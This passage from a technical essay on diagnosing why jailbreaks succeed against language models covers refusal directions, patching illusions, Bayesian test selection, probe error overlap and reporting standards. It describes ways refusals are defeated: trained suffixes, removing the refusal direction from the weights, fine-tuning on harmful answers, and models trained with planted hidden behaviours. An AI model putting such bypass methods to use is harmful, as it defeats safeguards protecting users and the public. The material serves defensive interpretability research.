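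Whether models use all of these directions is less certain. Wollschläger and colleagues trained every direction towards the same target answers, generated with the standard direction, and acknowledge that shared targets may limit how distinct the mechanisms are. They also showed that a prompt can affect one of the independent directions. Suffixes trained to suppress it jailbroke the model 36% of the time, but the training also rewarded an agreeable answer, so the suppression may not be why they worked.

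There are different kinds of refusal, which is another reason to be wary of a low reading along a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were ambiguous, incomplete or beyond their abilities after the direction for safety refusals was removed.

### The dormant-pathway dispute

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how the fourth case can arise when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole vector. For example, a component's activation might consist of two numbers. The first differs between the plain request and the jailbreak, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second could trigger a refusal, but it is 0 in both runs. The activation is then $x_p = (1, 0)$ for the plain request and $x_j = (-1, 0)$ for the jailbreak.

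Now patch along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$x_j + \left[(x_p - x_j)^\top v\right]v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The second number is now 1, a value it had in neither run, and the model refuses. The patch has switched on a pathway that the plain request never used, although it seems to have restored something that the jailbreak removed. Copying the whole vector would give (1, 0) and change nothing.

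In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in an MLP layer that earlier work had judged to contribute almost nothing to the name task. Patching it made the layer seem to encode the names' positions. They found similar directions for factual recall. They also found a direction that does seem to represent those positions faithfully, and they argue that patching the residual stream is less prone to the illusion.

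Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in 2024. According to a summary by Méloux and colleagues, one of Wu's arguments was that such a direction still predicts and controls the model's behaviour. That is true in the two-number example, where the projection onto $v$ separates the two runs and patching it brings back the refusal. But being able to control the refusal isn't enough to diagnose the jailbreak, because patching produces the refusal in a different way from the plain request.

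Tanyel and Ayvaz gave a more general account in *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026). They proved that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. In the example, patching along $v$ raises the second number by 1, patching along the perpendicular direction lowers it by 1, and patching both has no effect.

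They traced most of the excess to how researchers train the direction. In one experiment on film reviews, a direction trained to change the answer as much as possible moved it three times as far as replacing the entire input. When they trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. They found the same result across fourteen models when they patched just before the output. Deeper in the network, trained directions sometimes had an effect even where copying the whole vector had no significant effect.

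This makes some refusal results more doubtful than others. A difference-of-means direction is computed from the activations alone, so training can't have exaggerated its effect. Wollschläger and colleagues trained their directions to have an effect, so the concern applies directly to their results. It may also apply to the three Llama heads in the Safety Relay study, which cut harmful answers by more than all the heads in their layer together.

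### Backups and constant signals

A measurement can also mislead when other components compensate. Earlier work on GPT-2 found attention heads that do little until researchers switch off the main heads for the name task, and then take over. If harm recognition worked similarly, a researcher could switch off the real harm signal on a plain request, find that the model still refused, and wrongly conclude that the signal didn't matter.

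Chen and colleagues found an extreme example, though they attribute it to mechanisms that are already active rather than to backups. Three connections in GPT-2 complete 86.7% of the sentences correctly by themselves. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so testing them one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. But removing any two lowers accuracy to about 31%.

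The opposite error is to find that disabling a component has an effect and assume that the component carries the relevant information. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to help it name capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with values from questions about other capitals also did almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city.

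The same check would help with refusal. If a component carries the harm signal, replacing its output with one from another harmful request should preserve the refusal, and replacing it with one from a harmless request should weaken the refusal. If neither replacement affects the refusal but zeroing the output does, the component probably supplies something the model needs on every request.

### Identifying the stage without the circuit

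A researcher can diagnose a jailbreak without knowing exactly how the network works. If 20 circuits explain the jailbreak equally well, and the model fails to represent the harm in all of them, the researcher could diagnose {*B*} without knowing which circuit is right. None of the works cited here makes this argument, so it is best treated as a proposal.

Let $E$ be the set of valid explanations of a jailbreak, and let $\sigma(e)$ be the set of stages that explanation $e$ blames. The diagnosis is identifiable if

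$$\sigma(e) = \sigma(e') \quad \text{for all } e, e' \in E,$$

however many explanations $E$ contains. The results from Makou and colleagues make this plausible, because their circuits differed in structure but seemed to do the same thing.

Mahale's results are less encouraging, since the broader claims looked more stable only because there were fewer ways to disagree. Disagreement fell from 73.2% to 57.3% when the claims described only the early, middle or late layers. But with three possible claims, random pairs can disagree at most about two thirds of the time, so 57.3% is 86% of the maximum. With the original nine claims, 73.2% was 82% of the maximum.

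This doesn't refute the proposal, because layers are not stages. But researchers would have to define each stage by its function rather than its location, such as the early layers for recognition. *h* would be whatever signal responds to harm across different wordings and leads to commitment on plain requests.

Defining stages by function brings back the problem of multiple labels. The neuron in the XOR network had two valid labels because the case that would distinguish them never occurred. Similarly, on most ordinary prompts, "this request is harmful" and "refuse this request" either both apply or neither does, so one signal might fit either *h* or *r*. Zhao and colleagues separated the two using requests the model had handled wrongly. Other pairs of labels may differ only on a jailbreak, and then tests on ordinary requests can't show which label is right.

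To defend a stage-level diagnosis, researchers would need to set the rule for assigning circuits to stages before looking at any circuits, as Mahale did for layers. They would also need to search for circuits that differ as much as possible, as Chen and colleagues did, and keep only those that reproduce both the model's refusal of the plain request and its compliance with the jailbreak.

Even if 20 circuits drawn at random from the valid ones all pointed to *B*, up to about 14% of the valid circuits could still point to something else, at the usual 95% confidence level. A search that deliberately looks for different circuits might find an exception sooner, but it gives no such bound because its sample isn't random. Researchers would also have to repeat the search for each prompt or group of closely related prompts, because a model may use different mechanisms for different examples of the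 same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports evidence of this.

Agreement would mean little if the method attributed every jailbreak to *B*. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found a similar problem with circuits made of whole components. These circuits were consistent across examples of a task, but largely because the same MLP blocks appeared even in circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next.

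Researchers could check for this with models whose faults they already know. In a comparable test, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules and confirmed that the rules depended on different components. Their method detected the difference. For jailbreaks, researchers could train one small model to miss disguised harm, another to recognise it without committing to refuse, and a third to abandon refusals. The method should give a different diagnosis for each.

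If the circuits disagree about the stage, more than one of them may be right. Suppose a model has two routes to refusal, each with its own recognition and commitment, and either route is enough. The routes share *P*. When the model complies with a harmful request, the minimal conflicts are {*B₁*, *V₁*, *P*} and {*B₂*, *V₂*, *P*}, so the minimal diagnoses are

$$\{P\},\quad \{B_1, B_2\},\quad \{B_1, V_2\},\quad \{V_1, B_2\},\quad \{V_1, V_2\}.$$

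The original stage model doesn't distinguish between the two routes. {*B₁*, *V₂*} would become {*B*, *V*}, which would be discarded because {*B*} alone would also explain the answer. A researcher who measured only the first route would find *h* absent, restore it and see the refusal return. This would seem to confirm the diagnosis {*B*}, although the second route had recognised the harm and failed to act on it. If the developer then trained only the first route to recognise that disguise, a new disguise could jailbreak the model again.

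## Choosing the next test and reporting the diagnosis

Every test described so far can give a wrong reading. If a researcher enters a wrong reading into the stage model as a fact, it can rule out the stage that really failed. Entering readings as probabilities is safer, because an unreliable reading then shifts the odds without ruling out any stage. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes a method with the same problem. It uses a language model to look for contradictions among written claims, and the result is guaranteed only if the model never misjudges whether a set of claims is consistent.

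Sequential diagnosis is the task of choosing further tests until one highly probable diagnosis remains. The standard method comes from de Kleer and Williams, who chose each measurement based on the previous results. Nakos and Forbus (2024), in *Interactively Diagnosing Errors in a Semantic Parser*, used it to debug a hand-built language program that misread "Bob ate the wedge" because it had only the shape and golf club meanings of "wedge". Their program asks the user whichever question best separates the remaining diagnoses, and stops when one minimal diagnosis is left. If it runs out of useful questions first, the user is left with an ambiguity group of several diagnoses.

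### Updating the odds and picking a test

The method starts with a prior probability for each diagnosis. If $p(c)$ is the probability that stage $c$ is faulty, and stages fail independently, the prior for a set of faults $\Delta$ is

$$p(\Delta) = \prod_{c \in \Delta} p(c) \prod_{c \notin \Delta} \bigl(1 - p(c)\bigr).$$

In circuit diagnosis, the priors come from manufacturers' failure records. Nobody has such records for jailbreaks, so researchers have to base their priors on earlier diagnoses of similar attacks or guess. They should try several different priors.

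When a test $x$ gives the result $v$, Bayes' rule updates each probability:

$$p(\Delta \mid x = v) = \frac{p(x = v \mid \Delta)\, p(\Delta)}{p(x = v)}.$$

In de Kleer and Williams's circuits, most diagnoses predict a definite value for $x$, so $p(x = v \mid \Delta)$ is usually 0 or 1. For a probe, this probability is between 0 and 1 and depends on how often the probe is wrong.

To choose the next test, they measure the remaining uncertainty by its entropy,

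$$H = -\sum_{\Delta} p(\Delta) \log_2 p(\Delta),$$

which is 0 when one diagnosis is certain and about 1.58 bits when three are equally likely. The expected entropy after test $x$ is the average over its possible results:

$$H_e(x) = \sum_k p(x = v_k)\, H(x = v_k).$$

The best test has the lowest $H_e$. If a chain of four inverters gives a wrong final output and each inverter is equally likely to have failed, the best test is to measure halfway along, after the second inverter. If the first inverter is two and a half times as likely to fail as each of the others, it is better to measure right after the first.

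De Kleer and Williams assume that all measurements require the same resources, and mention differences only as a possible extension. A simple way to account for differences is to choose the test with the largest $(H - H_e(x))/\mathrm{cost}(x)$, where $\mathrm{cost}(x)$ is the resources that test $x$ requires. Reading a second probe from a saved run takes almost no time, while retraining a model to see whether a repair works can take days. De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping when one diagnosis reaches a probability of about 0.9, or higher if a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences.

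A developer can stop testing early if all the remaining diagnoses call for the same repair. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) takes a similar approach, grouping hypotheses into classes and choosing tests to separate the classes rather than the individual hypotheses. A doctor, for example, needs to know which treatment to give, and several conditions may call for the same one.

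### A worked case

The numbers in this example are invented. A model has answered a jailbreak, and exactly one stage has failed. The prior probability of failure is 0.3 for *B*, 0.5 for *V* and 0.2 for *P*. A harm probe reads "recognised" with probability 0.2 if *B* failed and 0.9 otherwise. A commitment probe reads "present" with probability 0.85 if *P* failed and 0.15 otherwise.

The researcher runs the harm probe first, and it reads "recognised". The probability of that reading was 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.69, so the new probability of *B* is 0.06/0.69, or about 0.09. The commitment probe then reads "absent".

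| | *B* | *V* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| After "recognised" | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| After "recognised" and "absent" | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

The harm probe was the better one to run first. The starting entropy is 1.49 bits. The harm probe leaves 1.21 bits if the result is "recognised" and 0.97 if it isn't, for an average of 1.14. The commitment probe would have left 1.23 on average. If the harm probe required more than about 1.35 times as many resources as the commitment probe, the latter would have reduced entropy more per unit of resources. The order makes no difference to the final probabilities once the researcher has run both.

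*V* is now at 0.83, short of 0.9. Running the same probes again won't help, because the activations at the prompt's tokens don't change between runs, but a repair would give new evidence. Suppose that restoring a signal brings back the refusal 80% of the time when the diagnosis implies it should, and 10% of the time when the diagnosis implies it shouldn't. Restoring *h* would then remove 0.18 bits of uncertainty on average. Restoring *r* would remove only 0.09, because it should bring back the refusal under both *V* and *B*, which is now the main alternative to *V*. If the researcher restores *h* and the model still complies, *V* rises to 0.91.

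### When the probes share errors

These calculations assume that, for a given fault, the two probes make errors independently. But both read the same residual stream, and researchers often train them on the same prompts, so an unusual prompt could mislead both.

The next table keeps each probe's error rates the same and changes how often the probes' errors coincide. With full overlap, the probe that errs less often is wrong only when the other probe is also wrong. Half overlap is midway between full overlap and independence.

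| Readings | Overlap | *B* | *V* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Recognised", "absent" | None | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| | Half | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| | Full | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| "Recognised", "present" | None | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| | Half | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| | Full | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

In the worked case, if the probes tend to make the same errors, *V* is more likely to be what failed. If *V* failed, both probes are right. If *B* or *P* failed, exactly one probe is wrong, which seldom happens when they err together.

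Assuming that the probes' errors are independent is dangerous with the second set of readings, because it would lead a researcher to nearly dismiss *B*. *B* can be the true fault there only if both probes are wrong. That happens 3% of the time if the errors are independent and 15% of the time if they fully overlap, so full overlap makes *B* almost five times as likely.

The probes' errors will probably overlap to some extent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured how much the errors of probes on different models overlap, on a scale where 1 is the maximum their error rates allow. The overlap averaged 0.48 for logistic-regression probes and 0.36 for difference-of-means probes. Comparing two probes for disagreement revealed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. The overlap may be higher or lower for two probes that detect different properties of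 one model.

Dependence between tests can also lead to a poor choice of the next test. Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016) explain in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* that picking the most informative test at each step works nearly as well as the best possible plan when the results are independent given the answer. Without that independence, this method can do arbitrarily badly, because two tests may be useful only together.

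A high commitment reading might point to *P* for attacks written in one style and to *V* for attacks written in another, with both styles equally common. Neither the reading nor the style alone would help identify the stage, but together they can identify it. One-step lookahead would give both tests a score of zero. Such a reversal is plausible, since many of Kirch and colleagues' probes did worse than chance on unseen attacks. Five tests make only ten pairs, so a researcher can score the pairs too.

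### When two stages may have failed

So far we have assumed that the case has only one fault. To include pairs, we can assume that the odds of failure are 0.3 for *B*, 0.5 for *V* and 0.2 for *P* (probabilities of 23%, 33% and 17%). Under the independence formula, the prior for a set of faults is proportional to the product of its members' odds. The single faults keep their old proportions, and {*B*, *V*} gets 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Without the triple fault, the products add up to 1.31, and dividing each one by 1.31 gives its prior.

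We also need to know the probe readings when two stages fail. Assume that a faulty *B* always removes *h*, a faulty *V* always removes *r*, and *r* never appears without *h*. Then the readings can't distinguish {*B*}, {*B*, *V*} and {*B*, *P*} from one another, or {*V*} from {*V*, *P*}.

| Diagnosis | Before any test | After "recognised" and "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| {*V*} | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| {*V*, *P*} | 0.08 | 0.13 |
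| {*B*} | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| {*P*} | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| {*B*, *V*} | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| {*B*, *P*} | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The probability that *V* alone failed drops from 0.83 to 0.67, although *V* still has an 85% chance of being among the faults. The chance of a double fault is about one in five, in which case repairing one stage won't be enough. No further probe reading from the original run can distinguish {*V*} from {*V*, *P*}, because the fault in *P* stays hidden until *r* reaches it.

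The best next test also changes, from restoring *h* with single faults to restoring *r*, the test that exposes a hidden fault in *P*. Restoring *r* now removes 0.25 bits on average, and restoring *h* removes only 0.15.

It is doubtful that the faults are independent, because an attacker who keeps editing a prompt until it works may well end up with one that defeats several stages at once. De Kleer and Williams say their method could handle dependent faults but would need a lot of data.

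### Estimating error rates without known faults

The calculation is accurate only if the error rates are. To measure how often a harm probe returns "recognised" after a belief fault, researchers need cases they know are belief faults, and they have no such cases for real jailbreaks.

Medicine and veterinary science often have the same problem. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* describes a common solution, the Hui–Walter method, which uses two tests on two populations. Let $\pi$ be the share of a population with the disease, $s_i$ the probability that test $i$ detects it, and $c_i$ the probability that test $i$ is negative in a healthy animal. Then

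$$\Pr(\text{both positive}) = s_1 s_2 \pi + (1 - c_1)(1 - c_2)(1 - \pi),$$

with similar formulas for the other combinations. Each population supplies three independent frequencies, which makes six in all, and there are six unknowns: two values of $s$, two of $c$ and two of $\pi$.

For jailbreaks, the tests could be two ways of detecting a belief fault, and the populations could be two families of attack. The method assumes that the families cause belief faults at different rates, that each test is equally accurate on both families, and that the tests err independently for a given fault. Kirch and colleagues' results make equal accuracy doubtful. Independence is also doubtful if both tests are probes, because they may measure the same thing. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* doesn't assume independence between two blood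 tests for a similar reason: both measure the same biological process.

Researchers also can't count on the data to reveal the problem. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated about half a million data sets in which two of four diagnostic tests shared errors. When they wrongly assumed independence, they typically overestimated those two tests' ability to detect the disease by about 9 percentage points, and sometimes by nearly 40. Standard checks identified the right pair in only 10% to 12% of data sets, and wrongly identified the two unrelated tests in 50% to 65%.

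### Planting faults on purpose

Researchers can avoid this problem by testing their methods on model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a known flaw.

The closest work to planting stage faults is Kabir and Tiganj's *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026). They used three methods to make Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests, and each produced near-maximum harmfulness scores. They then asked the models to judge the requests, and separately tried restoring the original refusal direction.

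| How they changed the model | Its judgement of harmful requests | Effect of restoring the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful answers | Collapsed | Almost none |
| Reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers | Close to the original model's | Partial repair |
| Editing the weights to remove the refusal direction | Worse in Qwen, almost unchanged in Llama | Strong repair |

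The first method looks like a belief fault, the second like a fault in *V* or *P*, and the third like a value fault. So models that comply equally often can fail in different ways, and simple tests can detect the difference. But the experiment's design partly guaranteed the strong repair in the last row, because the researchers put back what they had removed.

The apparent belief fault may just be general damage. After fine-tuning, Llama's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 76.9% to 2.4%, and its coding score fell from 68.3% to zero. A model in that state might misjudge harm because its judgement is poor in general. An instruction to reflect on safety first lowered the fine-tuned Qwen's harmfulness score only from 4.8 to 4.1 out of 5, but it lowered Llama's from 4.9 to 2.5, slightly more than the drop after reinforcement learning. Kabir and Tiganj's claim that the fine-tuned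 models hardly responded to this instruction therefore holds only for Qwen.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes checks for such side effects. The planted behaviour should appear when its trigger is present and not otherwise, and the model should keep its general abilities and still write and process text much as the original model did. The checks matter because damage changes what the diagnostic tools find. In 19 models with planted quirks, the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into likely words, revealed the quirk better in models that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues suggest training on preferences between answers instead of on example answers, then averaging the new weights with the original ones.

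The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily a tool can identify it, even when the behaviour is equally strong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They then trained 96 more models to imitate the first 61. A language model trained to interpret activations identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% in the imitators. The ranking of the training methods also changed between quirks. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made in many ways.

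Larger models show the same dependence. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours in 56 models and had an AI agent investigate them. With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which has the model continue many varied pieces of text, raised this to 58.0%. Most of the gain came from models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and detection improved much less for models that had learned it from demonstrations.

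None of these projects planted belief, value and planning faults one at a time. To do that for jailbreaks, researchers could tie each fault to a harmless trigger phrase, so that the model refuses the plain request and fails only when the phrase appears. Kabir and Tiganj's models differ from a jailbroken model because they comply with plain requests. Researchers would also have to confirm, without relying on the probe they want to evaluate, that each model has the intended fault.

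They would need many such models. Suppose a harm probe wrongly reads "recognised" in 4 of 20 models with planted belief faults. The estimated rate is 0.2, as in the worked case, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.44. Assuming single faults and independent errors, the final probability of *V* would be 0.90 at the lower limit and 0.73 at the upper. Testing thousands of prompts on one of these models wouldn't narrow the interval the way testing more models would, because all the results would share the quirks of that one model's training.

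### What to put in the report

A report should first state the stage model, including whether it allows double faults and whether it assumes that a faulty stage always fails. In the double-fault case, the same two readings gave *V* alone a probability of either 0.83 or 0.67, depending on the stage model. The report should also identify the exact AI model and prompt, and list every test in order, including those with unclear results.

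The diagnosis should list the whole ambiguity group, with probabilities if the error rates justify them. In the worked case, the readings favour {*V*} but can't distinguish it from {*V*, *P*}, and {*B*} remains possible, so reporting only "value fault" would be too strong.

A report that uses probes needs at least three controls. The first is a probe trained on random labels, because probes can score well on meaningless tasks, as *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes. The second is a trivial rule for comparison. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two probes did worse than a rule based only on length in all 20 runs of one comparison. The third is a test on unfamiliar material. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which looks for signs of error inside models, holds out whole problems with all their variants, and separately holds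 out one type of error at a time. For jailbreaks, that would mean holding out whole requests and whole families of attack. Repairs need the controls described earlier, such as random vectors and harmless requests.

Finally, the report should include a prediction that could turn out wrong and that differs from what a rival diagnosis implies. The researchers should write it down before they run the test. For {*V*}, they could predict that restoring *h* will fail and restoring *r* will succeed.

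The team can also predict which training will stop the attack and which new prompts will succeed. If the diagnosis is {*V*}, the repair by Chua and colleagues that links the harm and refusal signals should stop the attack. If it is {*P*}, training on examples where the refusal signal collapses just before the answer should work better. For new prompts, a diagnosis of {*V*} would lead the team to predict that other forceful appeals will also succeed.

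The report should also include failed predictions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested three measures of a model's internal structure on 30 adversarial prompts and found that none was significantly related to whether a prompt succeeded. Only four of the prompts succeeded, so even a fairly useful measure could have shown no significant relationship. A team should work out beforehand how many successes and failures it needs.

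### Judging another team's diagnosis

- Does the model refuse the plain request, and does its answer to the jailbreak contain usable harmful content?
- Did the team test its stage model on ordinary requests, where a wrong stage model could have failed?
- Which other diagnoses fit the same readings, including double faults?
- Did the error rates come from attacks and models that played no part in building the probes?
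- Does the leading diagnosis stay ahead with different priors and with overlapping errors?
- Did the probes beat random labels and a trivial rule, and did the repairs beat random vectors without making the model refuse harmless requests?
- Did the team write down a prediction in advance that a rival diagnosis would have got wrong?
- Does the team limit its claim to the model and prompts it tested?
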